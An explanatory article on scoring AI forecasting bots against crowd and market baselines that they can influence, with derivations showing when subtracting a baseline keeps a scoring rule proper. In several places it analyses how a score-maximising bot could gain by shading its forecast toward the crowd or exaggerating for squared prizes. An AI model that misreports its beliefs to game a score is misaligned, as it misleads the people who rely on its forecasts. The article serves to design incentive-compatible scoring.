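# Scoring AI forecasts against a crowd or market that the AI itself influences

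## How forecasts are scored against a crowd or a market

A probability forecast is a claim such as "there is a 70% chance that this bill becomes law by June". Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule uses the forecast and the outcome to calculate a score. Many forecasting platforms then subtract the score that a reference forecast, called the baseline, earned on the same question. The baseline is usually the combined forecast of a crowd or the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens. The difference is a relative score, and many claims about whether AI systems forecast better than people are based on relative scores.

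Suppose that ten forecasters answer the question about the bill. Nine are people, and their forecasts average 50%. The tenth is a bot, an automated account that today usually runs on a large language model, and it reports 70%. The organiser rewards the bot for beating the plain average of all ten forecasts, which is 52%, two points higher than it would be without the bot. If the bot had reported 90%, the average would have been 54%, and if it had reported 30%, the average would have been 48%. Because the bot's report slightly shifts the forecast it has to beat, reporting 70% no longer earns the best expected reward, even if the bot believes the probability is exactly 70%.

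Bots are compared with baselines like this in several places. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a benchmark that runs major models on its questions with a standard prompt and holds tournaments in which developers' bots compete for $175,000 a year. It compares them with the site's ordinary users and with its Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus pays to forecast because of their track records. Some developers also enter bots in tournaments open to people. Others compare their models with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. A bot with an account and some money can trade on the market that serves as its baseline.

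### The Brier score and the log score

Let p be the probability that the forecaster reports, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference, (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. The same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

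Both rules are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster put on the outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who reports the true chance of about 17% averages 0.72, but she would average 0.80 by reporting 5%.

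The table compares that naive rule with the two proper ones for a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance. Each entry is her expected score, which weights the score if the event happens by 0.7 and the score if it doesn't by 0.3.

| Report | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
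| 80% | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.765 |

Under the naive rule, the forecaster's expected score keeps improving as she reports more confidence, while under both proper rules it is best at 70%. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q, and her report does not affect the second. For the log score, the slope of the expected score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only when p = q.

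The Brier and log scores diverge near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in log score if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. When she is wrong, the same move worsens her Brier score only slightly, from 0.980 to 0.998. Metaculus chose the log score for this sensitivity because many of the events it wants to forecast are rare and consequential. The choice of rule can also matter when training a model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model under five proper rules and tested them on 965 held-out questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the log-trained copy), and the log-trained copy had the best log score. The gaps are small and the main comparison used a single training run per rule, so it is weak evidence for preferring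 either rule.

Properness also assumes that forecasters want the highest expected score, but prizes can give them a different goal, whatever the baseline. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question tournament against 30 others. Honest reports put her in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, because when only the top places win prizes, standing out from the field matters more than accuracy. Metaculus divides its prize pools in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed score, and describes that method as "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions.

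### Why subtract anything

The leftover term, q(1 − q), makes raw scores hard to compare. Someone who knows the exact probability of every event still expects a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on questions with a 5% chance. If one such forecaster answers only the first kind of question and another only the second, the second looks about five times better, though both are equally skilled. Raw averages also reward skipping uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly.

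Comparing a forecaster with the crowd on the same question removes most of the effect of the question's difficulty. If both know that a coin is fair, both expect a Brier score of 0.25, and the difference is zero. Metaculus gives this as a reason for its main relative score, which lets people with little time choose different questions and still be compared. The correction is imperfect, because forecasters who care about their average margin still have a reason to avoid questions on which the crowd is confident. If the crowd gives a 5% chance to an event that does not happen, a forecast of 0% beats it by only 0.0025.

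A simpler option is a fixed baseline, such as the flat 50% that Metaculus compares forecasts with on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus calls the result the "Baseline score", though "chance-baseline score" is less ambiguous. The formula is 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5)/ln 2, where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. No forecaster can move this baseline, but it contains no information about the question, so it cannot correct for difficulty. That correction requires a baseline from someone or something that has looked at the question, which in practice means other forecasters or traders.

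Developers who train models by reinforcement learning subtract a baseline for a related reason. Turtel and colleagues had their model answer each question eight times, scored each answer against the outcome, and subtracted the average of the eight scores from each one. Training then favours answers that score better than the model's other attempts at the same question, and does not penalise all eight because the question was hard.

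### Crowd forecasts, other forecasters' scores and market prices

The most familiar baseline is a crowd aggregate, a mean or median of many forecasts. Metaculus publishes one called the Community Prediction, which for yes-or-no questions is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its legacy Relative score, an older tournament rule, used the natural log of the ratio of the forecast to the community median, so a forecast of 80% on an event that happened, against a median of 40%, earned ln 2, or about 0.69. The Metaculus tournament page describes the baseline as the community median, while the FAQ describes it as the median of all *other* predictions. The incentive to report honestly depends on whether the median includes the forecaster's own number.

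Metaculus began replacing that score in late 2023, partly because the Community Prediction is very hard to beat and most people's scores were negative, which many found demoralising. Its successor, the Peer score, uses a second kind of baseline, the average of the other forecasters' scores. The idea goes back to *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which centred each forecaster's payment on the average payment to everyone else. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores on the question, multiplied by 100.

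If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50% and it happens, their log scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.693. The other two forecasters' scores average −0.602, so the first forecaster's Peer score is 100 × (−0.223 + 0.602), or +37.9.

| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| 60% | −5.3 | +23.5 |
| 50% | −32.6 | +57.0 |

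Each column sums to zero because one forecaster's lead over another is the other's deficit. The formula gives the score at a single moment. Metaculus averages this score over the time the question is open, except in its spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment.

Beating the average of other forecasters' scores is easier than beating the score of their average forecast. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that the Peer score effectively compares a forecast with the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, which is lower than their ordinary mean whenever they disagree. If two people forecast 90% and 10%, a third who knows nothing about the subject and reports the midpoint, 50%, earns a Peer score of +51.1 whichever way the question resolves. For the same reason, the Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score. A bot with a positive Peer score has therefore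 beaten the typical participant but may still be well behind the crowd's combined forecast.

Market prices are the third baseline. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built a test and training set from 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. They treated the price of a "yes" contract as the probability of yes, and rescaled the prices to sum to one when an event had several possible outcomes. They dropped events with too little trading because a stale price is poor evidence of what traders believe. Their market-relative measure is the model's log score minus the market's. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses a squared-error version called Alpha, which is the market's Brier score minus the model's, with the price taken at the deadline for submitting forecasts. A positive number means the model did better.

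Thin liquidity, herding and participants' mistakes can distort prices, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field (Xu et al., 2026). The survey discusses prices as training targets, where a model would learn these errors. When a price is the baseline for scoring, any model that avoids the errors gains points.

### When subtraction leaves the incentive alone

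Keep q for what the forecaster believes and p for what she reports. Let c be the average forecast of everyone else, w her own weight (the share of the crowd average that comes from her), and m the aggregate that results:

m = wp + (1 − w)c

With the bot and the bill, p is 70%, c is 50%, w is one tenth and m is 52%.

Subtracting a baseline leaves a proper score proper if the forecaster can change neither the baseline nor the outcome. Her expected relative score is her own expected score minus the baseline's. If the baseline's expected score doesn't depend on her report p, subtracting it shifts the expected score of every possible report by the same amount, so the best report stays the same. For example, a fixed baseline of 50% has a log score of −0.693 whether or not the event happens. Against it, the log scores in the table for a 70% belief become +0.061, +0.082, +0.054 and −0.071, with the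 peak still at 70%. The forecaster doesn't need to know the baseline, and the other forecasters can revise their forecasts every hour, as long as the baseline doesn't respond to p.

Writers on scoring have mostly assumed that the forecaster doesn't affect the baseline. In their analysis of a relative Brier score, Sempere and Lawsen replace the crowd's term with a constant because it is "outside the forecaster's control". This is close to true for one person among several hundred, but not for a bot in a crowd of ten. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, make the assumption more explicit. They define a strictly proper payment by holding everyone else's reports fixed while one player varies hers, and they show that the guarantee fails once players coordinate. A forecaster's report can affect the baseline directly, by entering its formula, or indirectly,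 by swaying what other people report or trade. Some forecasts also change the chance of the event itself, so q changes with p.

The comparison also has to subtract the reference score rather than divide by it. A proper score stays proper when it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it, as *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) notes, but dividing it by something that varies with the forecasts or the outcome can make it improper. Weather forecasters often report skill scores, which divide a forecast's error by a reference forecast's error, and Wilson (2008) warns that these are only asymptotically proper. A common training method for language models has a similar flaw. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can shift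 the probability that training favours. By its formula for large groups, if scores are twice as spread out when the event happens as when it does not, training pulls a model whose evidence supports 70% towards about 54%. Subtracting the average without dividing does not cause this shift.

That last result holds even though the group average includes the score of the answer that the trainer is judging. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a forecaster's own *score* goes into an average of n scores, subtracting the average removes one nth of her score and otherwise involves only other people's scores. In the three-person example, 80% would score +25.3 instead of +37.9, exactly two thirds as much. The same reduction applies to whatever she reports, so an honest forecast still has the best expected score. The organiser in the case of the bill instead averaged the bot's *probability*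 into the crowd forecast and scored the result. The baseline's Brier score is then (wp + (1 − w)c − y)², and because p is inside the square, including it does more than scale the bot's relative score by a constant.

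## When a forecast is averaged into its own crowd baseline

If the bot forecasting the bill believes that the chance is 70%, it earns the most by reporting about 68%. The organiser pays it the crowd's squared error minus its own:

reward = (m − y)² − (p − y)²

Here m is the crowd average, which includes the bot's own report p with weight w. In the expected Brier score, the leftover term q(1 − q) is the same for the bot and the crowd, so it cancels, and the expected reward is

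(m − q)² − (p − q)²

Raising p slightly raises m by w times as much, so the expected reward peaks where w(m − q) = p − q. Substituting m = wp + (1 − w)c and solving for p gives the best report:

p* = q + w(c − q)/(1 + w)

The best report lies between the bot's belief and the average of everyone else's forecasts. It equals the belief only if the bot has no weight in the crowd or that average matches the belief. For the bill, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.7)/1.1, or about 0.682.

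This formula is derived from the organiser's rule and is not a published result or a measurement of how forecasters behave. The same is true of the calculations below for log scores, averages of scores, medians and individual platforms' rules. The general findings on skill scores and participation rates come from published papers.

### Why a little shading pays

A forecaster can beat the crowd by a wider margin by shading her forecast towards it, because her honest forecast improves the crowd average and shading reduces that improvement.

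In a crowd of two, w is one half. Suppose the forecaster believes 80% and the other member reports 50%. If she reports honestly, the average is 65% and her expected reward is 0.0225. If she reports 79% instead, her own expected error rises by only 0.0001, because expected squared error is almost flat near its minimum. The average falls to 64.5%, further from her belief, and its expected error rises by 0.0015. Each further one-point reduction adds more to her own expected error than the last, and her expected reward peaks at 0.0300 when she reports 70%. That is a third higher than her reward for honesty, and it lowers the crowd average to 60%.

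The table gives the best report at several weights, again for a belief of 80% when the others average 50%.

| Own weight | Best report | Crowd average if she is honest | Crowd average if she shades | Expected reward if honest | Expected reward if shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0.0882 | 0.0882 |
| 10% | 77.3% | 53.0% | 52.7% | 0.0729 | 0.0736 |
| 25% | 74.0% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 0.0506 | 0.0540 |
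| 50% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

A forecaster's best report is never more than halfway from her belief to the others' average. Shading her report this way multiplies her expected reward by 1/(1 − w²), where w is her weight in the baseline, so the gain shrinks much faster than the weight. It is 33% at a weight of one half and only 1% at a weight of one tenth. The effect is negligible in a large crowd. Metaculus had 173 bots in its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, and in a plain average of that many forecasts the best report for a belief of 80% would be 79.8%. That tournament ranks bots by Peer scores, so this kind of shading would not help them. Shading matters only in small crowds and in aggregates that give some forecasters extra weight. For example, a bot that updates every day can have much more than an equal share of a crowd forecast that favours recent reports.

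She needs only a rough guess of the others' average forecast, c, to decide which way to shade her own and by how much, because the slope of her expected reward depends on c only through its expected value. If she has no idea whether the others are above or below her, her best guess for c is her own belief, and reporting that belief honestly is optimal. A bot that can read the current crowd forecast before it answers is in a much better position to shade than one that cannot.

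Suppose that all n forecasters shade their reports this way, and that they have equal weight, know one another's reports and stick to their own beliefs. Each then reports a forecast one nth of the way from her belief to the crowd average, and the average doesn't change. Two forecasters with beliefs of 80% and 50% would report 72.5% and 57.5%, which still average 65%. But the reports are closer together than the beliefs, so anyone who uses the gap between forecasters to judge uncertainty will underestimate it. Shading distorts the average when one forecaster does it and the rest report honestly, which seems more likely when a bot trained to maximise its score joins a crowd of people.

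### The log score

With the log score, the reward is the forecaster's log score minus that of the crowd average. The slope of the crowd's expected log score has the same form as that of her own, with m in place of p, and m moves only w times as fast as p does. The best report therefore satisfies

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = w[q/m − (1 − q)/(1 − m)]

The best report here has no formula as simple as the one for the Brier score, but it is easy to find numerically. With a belief of 80%, others at 50% and a weight of one half, the best report is about 72%, which raises the expected reward to 0.066, from 0.054 for reporting 80%. With a weight of one tenth, the best report is 78.1%.

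Both shifts are smaller than under the Brier score because the crowd in this example is less confident than the forecaster. If she instead believes 50% and the others average 90%, a weight of one tenth makes her best report 53.6% under the Brier score and 57.8% under the log score. The log score is so sensitive near 0% and 100% that pushing a confident crowd slightly closer to either extreme can make its score much worse when it turns out to be wrong. Platforms that chose the log score because they care about rare events therefore face more distortion than they would under the Brier score when a forecaster doubts a confident crowd.

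### The score of the average and the average of the scores

The organiser could keep the bot in the crowd and still make honesty optimal by using the average of the ten forecasts' scores as the baseline, instead of the score of the average forecast. The only effect of including the bot's own score would then be to shrink its reward by a tenth.

The average squared error of a set of forecasts equals the squared error of their average plus their spread, meaning their average squared distance from that average. Averaging the scores therefore gives the forecaster what she would get from scoring the average, plus the spread. Shading reduces the spread, and she loses more from that than she gains from moving the average away from her true belief. In the crowd of two, an honest report of 80% scores 0.0225 plus a spread of 0.0225, or 0.0450 in total. A report of 70% scores 0.0300 plus a spread of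 0.0100, or 0.0400 in total.

The two rules are easy to confuse because people use the name "relative Brier score" for both. Sempere and Lawsen define it as the forecaster's score minus the aggregate's score. But when they prove that copying the crowd beats leaving a question blank, they subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores, and the proof works only with that version. As with the Peer score, a copier who reports the midpoint between two other forecasts beats the average of their scores whichever way the question resolves. Her forecast is the same as their average forecast, so subtracting that forecast's score from hers gives exactly zero.

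The same choice comes up in training. If Turtel and colleagues had subtracted the score of their model's average answer, instead of the average score of its eight answers, each answer would have made up one eighth of the forecast it was compared with. If the evidence supported 80% and the other seven answers averaged 50%, the reward would then have been highest for an answer of about 77%.

### Medians

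Forecasting platforms often use a median, which is usually harder for a single forecaster to move than a mean. Suppose four of five equally weighted forecasters report 30%, 50%, 60% and 90%. If the fifth reports anything between 50% and 60%, her report is the median. If she goes lower, the median stays at 50%, and if she goes higher, it stays at 60%.

Honesty is optimal in this case. If she believes 80%, an honest report leaves the median at 60% and gives her an expected reward of 0.04. To lower the median, she would have to report less than 60%. Between 50% and 60%, her report is the median, so her reward is zero. Below 50%, her report is further from her belief than the median is, so her expected reward is negative. The argument works for any odd number of equally weighted forecasts. It also works for the log score, because her expected score falls steadily as her report moves away from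 her belief in either direction.

A weighted median, such as the Community Prediction, behaves the same way as long as the weights don't depend on what she reports and the median is a single forecast. Giving her forecast more weight only moves the two fixed values further apart.

But the incentive is weaker than it sounds. A forecaster who believes 55% in the example earns zero for any report from 50% to 60%, so she scores the same whether she reports her true belief or another number in that range. An example that Metaculus published in 2022 to explain its legacy Relative score includes a more extreme case, in which three imaginary forecasters stand at 10%, 25% and 90% on the second day of a question about the Tokyo Olympics. The middle forecaster scores zero for the day and would have done so with any forecast from 10% to 90%, so her score gives almost no information about how good her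 forecast was.

With an even number of forecasts, the median is usually taken as the average of the middle two, and shading can again raise a forecaster's expected reward. Suppose the others report 30%, 50% and 90%. As long as the fourth forecaster reports between 30% and 90%, the median is the average of her report and 50%, so her report has a weight of one half. If she believes 80%, her best report is 70%, which raises her expected reward from 0.0225 to 0.0300, just as in the crowd of two.

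Adding more forecasters at the extremes doesn't reduce that weight. Even in a crowd of a thousand, a report that lands next to the middle forecast makes up half of the median. Large crowds are protected because the forecasts on either side of the middle one are usually close together, so most people's beliefs lie well outside the range where their reports can move the median. If the other three had reported 30%, 50% and 60%, honestly reporting 80% would earn 0.0625, and no report of 60% or less would earn more than 0.0225.

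On the first day of the Metaculus example, two forecasters stand at 10% and 20%, and the table scores both against their median of 15%, in which each forecast has equal weight. If the first forecaster believes 10% and the second stays at 20%, her best report under this rule is about 12.5%. Reporting that instead of 10% raises her expected log reward for the day from 0.011 to 0.013. The post stresses the importance of a proper score, but its own arithmetic for that day makes the score improper. It is unclear whether the live leaderboards ever used the same arithmetic, because Metaculus' descriptions of the baseline conflict.

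### Platform rules that include the scored forecaster

The basketball site Cleaning the Glass runs a prediction competition with an unusually clear version of the rule. According to its *Predict Scoring FAQ*, for every hour that a question is open, the site takes the median of all users' latest predictions and scores each user by subtracting the user's Brier score from the median's. A user whose Brier score is 0.1 lower than the median's earns one point a day. The site tells users that if an event would truly happen 70% of the time, they can't do better than predicting 70%.

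That is true of the Brier score itself, and of the reward whenever the number of users is odd. With an even number, it can fail. If four users have the forecasts from the last example and nobody changes theirs for 200 days, honestly reporting 80% earns an expected 45 points, while reporting 70% earns 60 (using the single-square Brier score and the usual convention for even medians). In practice, users come and go, so a player rarely knows whether the number will be odd or even. If another user forecasting 50% were equally likely to be present or absent, the best report would be about 76%, and reporting 70% would earn less than reporting 80%.

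GJ Open, a public forecasting site, compares each user's daily Brier score with the median score of all users who have an active forecast that day, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. On yes-or-no questions, this is a better rule than scoring the median forecast. The two rules give the same baseline when the number of users is odd, because ordering users by forecast also orders them by score. When the number is even, averaging the two middle *scores* removes the reward for shading, for the same reason that averaging everyone's scores does.

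On questions with three or more options, the order of the users can differ from one outcome to another, and in a very small crowd an honest forecast can score much worse than a dishonest one. Suppose one user puts 80% on option A and 10% each on B and C, while another puts 80% on B and 10% each on A and C. A third user thinks the three options are equally likely. GJ Open adds up the squared errors over the options, so lower scores are better and the worst possible score is 2.

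| Outcome | The other two users' scores | Third user's margin over the median if honest | Third user's margin if she puts 80% on C and 10% each on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 and 1.46 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.46 and 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.46 and 1.46 | 0.79 | 1.40 |

If A or B happens, the exaggerated forecast scores 1.46, but so does one of the other users, which makes the median 1.46 too. Her margin is then zero, even though her forecast was badly wrong. Exaggerating raises her expected margin from 0.26 to 0.47. With hundreds of users, her score would barely move the median and the advantage would mostly disappear, so this is more of a concern for small private tournaments that copy the rule than for GJ Open's popular questions.

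GJ Open's score has another flaw, which persists in a large crowd. The site multiplies a user's margin by her participation rate, the share of the question's days on which she had a forecast standing. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this makes the score improper whether or not a crowd score is subtracted. If a question that could have run for a year closes early, someone who forecast from the first day still has a participation rate of 100%. Early forecasts therefore count for more if the event happens soon. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves no. The opening forecast with the best expected score is 74%. A bot optimising its position on such a leaderboard could gain far more from this flaw than from influencing the median.

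On Metaculus, the clipping argument applies to yes-or-no questions but not to numeric ones, such as how many cars a company will deliver. For numeric questions, each forecaster submits a whole probability distribution, and by default Metaculus averages these, while it takes the median for yes-or-no questions. A bot's distribution is therefore part of the average at every possible value, as in the case of the bill. Under the log score, a bot that is more certain than the others gains by flattening its distribution towards theirs.

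The Peer score that Metaculus now uses avoids this problem because it averages other forecasters' scores. The problem returns if a developer trains a bot using the difference between its score and the Community Prediction's score on numeric questions as the reward, while the bot's forecasts are still included in the Community Prediction.

### Dividing by the baseline

Meteorologists ran into a related problem with skill scores decades ago. With the Brier score, a skill score is

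1 − (forecaster's error)/(reference forecast's error)

A skill score gives a perfect forecast 1 and the reference forecast 0. The reference is usually the historical frequency of the event, so the forecaster has no influence on it. Even so, Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

Dividing a forecaster's error by the reference's error can reward her for misreporting her belief, because the reference's error depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference forecast is 30% and she believes 50%. The reference's squared error is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes her own errors count more than five times as much when the event doesn't happen. Her best report is therefore about 16%, which is below the reference even though her belief is above it. Subtracting the reference's error instead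 would leave her best report at 50%.

Averaging over many forecasts before dividing removes most of this distortion. In 1973 Murphy examined two skill scores, one computed separately for each forecast and one computed for a whole collection, and found that both were improper. The first could encourage considerable hedging, meaning reports that differ from the forecaster's belief. The second generally encouraged only a little, and became approximately strictly proper at around 100 forecasts, because with that many questions the result of any single one barely changes the total in the denominator. Murphy also identified standardised versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper, so a score can have a convenient scale without encouraging hedging.

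The incentive is not the only objection to skill scores. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues that the skill-score versions of the Brier and log scores are biased, and that dividing by the baseline's score discards useful information for comparing two forecasting systems.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the incentive to shade if the crowd baseline includes the forecaster's own forecast. Suppose that on every question she believes 80%, the others average 50%, and her forecast makes up half of the baseline. Her long-run skill score is 0.123 if she reports honestly and 0.151 if she always reports 72%. Shading also raises her expected score if the organiser subtracts one score from the other instead of taking their ratio. The reward for shading is part of the expected score on every question, so a longer tournament only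 makes that reward easier for a bot to detect.

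## Leaving the scored forecaster out of the baseline

The organiser of the contest about the bill can remove the reward for shading by comparing the bot with the other nine forecasters only. Their average is 50% whatever the bot reports, so the bot can't move its baseline by changing its own forecast. This is a leave-one-out baseline. The reward becomes

reward = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

The only change is that c, the others' average, replaces the crowd average m. The expected reward is

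(c − q)² − (p − q)²

The report p now appears only in the second square, which is smallest when p equals the bot's belief q. Under the old rule, the average in the first square also contained p, and shading p made that square larger. Reporting 70% now gives an expected score of 0.0400, while reporting 68.2%, the best report under the old rule, gives 0.0397.

The argument holds however the organiser combines the other nine forecasts, whether by mean, median or weighted average, and it holds for the log score as well as the Brier score. It also holds if the bot learns from the other forecasts. If reading them lowers its belief to 62%, its best report is 62%.

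### Conditions that the formula cannot guarantee

Removing p from the formula is enough only if p can't affect the reward in any other way. The other forecasters must not react to the bot's report. If they read it and each moves a tenth of the way towards it, their average becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times p, and the bot faces the same incentive as when the organiser included p in the average. The bot must also have only one account, because a second account would count as one of the "others". And its report must not change the chance that the bill passes, or q would depend on p.

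The last condition is that the organiser uses the score in a way that makes the bot's incentive to maximise its average score, because a proper score rewards honesty on average. This holds if the organiser pays a fixed number of dollars per point, but not if the organiser gives the whole prize to the winner or pays in proportion to the square of the score.

### Metaculus' move to the Peer score

Metaculus switched to its Peer score and chance-baseline score in November 2023. According to the tournament page and the document explaining the change, the legacy Relative score used the Community Prediction, which includes the forecaster, but according to the FAQ it used the median of everyone else.

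The Tokyo example also includes the first forecaster in the baseline, which is why Metaculus gives her −0.41 for the first day instead of −0.69. The FAQ also uses base-2 logarithms in the old formula, although Metaculus had announced in April 2022 that its tournament leaderboards were switching to natural logarithms. The FAQ may therefore describe the old score only loosely.

The Peer score clearly leaves the forecaster out of the baseline. Metaculus listed properness among its four design goals, but its published reasons for the change from Relative scores did not include a forecaster's influence on the median. They included complaints that most people's scores were negative and a wish to be free to improve the Community Prediction. Metaculus had put off upgrading the algorithm because a better crowd forecast would have lowered everyone's Relative scores. It credited Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote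 the tournament simulation, with first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score.

Leaving each forecaster out of the old baseline would have dealt with the incentive but not the complaint. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 50%, the event happens, and the organiser compares each person's Brier score with that of the other two's average forecast. Their margins are +0.163, −0.038 and −0.160, which add up to less than zero, whereas peer scores add up to zero. With squared errors the total can never be positive, because the squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual forecasts' squared errors.

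### Paying forecasters out of each other's stakes

Economists have studied the same comparison in wagering mechanisms, where each player submits a forecast and a stake. In the weighted-score mechanism that Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008, a player receives her stake times the difference between her score and the stake-weighted average of everyone's scores. Including her own score in that average only shrinks her payment, multiplying it by the other players' share of the total stake.

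The shrinking is harmless if the other stakes are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose, though, that she stakes $1 and believes the chance is 50%, while the only other player knows the outcome and stakes $3 if the event will happen and $1 if it won't. The other player's share of the total is then three quarters if the event happens and one half if it doesn't. Her own errors therefore count one and a half times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so her best report under the Brier score is 60%.

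Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, remove this distortion with a leave-one-out baseline. A player's payoff is her stake times her lead over the others, minus a tax proportional to the square of the stake. She does best by forecasting honestly, however the others behave and whatever she thinks they know. Under the older mechanism, a player who expects to beat the average should stake as much as the rules allow, and anyone else should stake nothing. With the tax, a player's best stake is proportional to the lead she expects, so the organiser can use stakes as weights when combining the forecasts.

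The paper gives two versions of the baseline, and the choice between them matters for any leave-one-out score. One version averages the other players' scores. Like the Peer score, it lets a player who knows nothing gain by reporting the midpoint between the others' forecasts when they disagree. The other version scores the other players' average forecast, which prevents this.

Scoring the others' average forecast can produce a different oddity, in which a player gains when a rival improves. Suppose she believes the probability is 50% and her two rivals forecast 90% and 10%. If the rival at 90% moves to 50%, the others' average drops from 50% to 30%, and her expected lead rises from zero to 0.04. If the organiser averages the rivals' scores instead, the same move cuts her expected lead from 0.16 to 0.08.

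Leave-one-out payments also have drawbacks. The older mechanism always pays out exactly what the players lose, while Luo and colleagues' version can pay out more than it takes in, up to a limit that depends on the tax rate but not on the number of players. Under the older mechanism, splitting a stake between two accounts with the same forecast also leaves the combined payment unchanged, a property that *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) calls sybilproofness. Leave-one-out payments lack this property because each account's baseline includes the other account.

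Luo and colleagues tested their mechanism with four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on question-answering sets and an artificial forecasting set. The combined predictions were about as good as those of methods with access to every model's internal state. Only the part that chose the stakes learned from the payments, while the forecasting models stayed frozen. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn sensible stakes, but it couldn't have shown a model learning to misreport. The argument that forecasts will be honest still depends on the proof.

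No relative score rewards a forecast that is only as good as everyone else's, even if it contains information the others lack. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) adds a payment for usefulness. A buyer posts her own forecast and the price she will pay per unit of improvement. The sellers share that payment according to how much each contributed, and they also compete among themselves in a weighted-score contest.

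### Why prizes bring the problem back

Metaculus awards prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer score, and anyone whose sum is below zero gets nothing. Squaring is meant to give the best forecasters a bigger share. Sylvain, writing for Metaculus in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that prizes proportional to the sum itself would have given everyone a very small share. In his tests on past tournaments, squaring would have given the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average, compared with 41% under the old rule, and the top ten 73%, up from 61%.

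The table uses the $1,000 example from Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, and adds what a proportional rule would have paid.

| Total Peer score | Prize if proportional to the score | Prize if proportional to the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $571 | $762 |
| 600 | $286 | $190 |
| 300 | $143 | $48 |
| Below zero | $0 | $0 |

Squaring rewards risk because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. A forecaster who exaggerates lowers her expected total slightly but raises the variance, and the floor at zero limits her loss if the gamble fails.

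Suppose that she believes 70% on every question while everyone else reports 60%. An honest report earns a Peer score of +15.4 when the event happens and −28.8 when it doesn't, or +2.2 on average. Over 100 independent questions, her expected prize is highest if she reports about 74.5% each time. This lowers her expected total from 216 to 165 but raises her expected prize by about 20%. Over 1,000 questions, her best report is between 70% and 71%, and the gain is about 0.4%. (The calculation treats her total as normally distributed and assumes that she is too small to affect the sum of everyone's squares.)

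The distortion shrinks roughly in proportion to the expected total, so it matters most for people with totals near zero. Someone who averages +20 per question, as Sylvain's good forecaster does, expects 2,000 points from 100 questions. If her scores varied as much as in the example, the variance would add only about 1% to her expected square. In 2024 the Metaculus FAQ called the rule "effectively proper for the top quartile" and said that forecasters near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating. The 2026 version says "essentially proper" and omits the exception. The extra money is indeed tiny, because it is a 20% gain on a very small prize. But a developer who tunes a mediocre bot to maximise its winnings would be tuning it to exaggerate.

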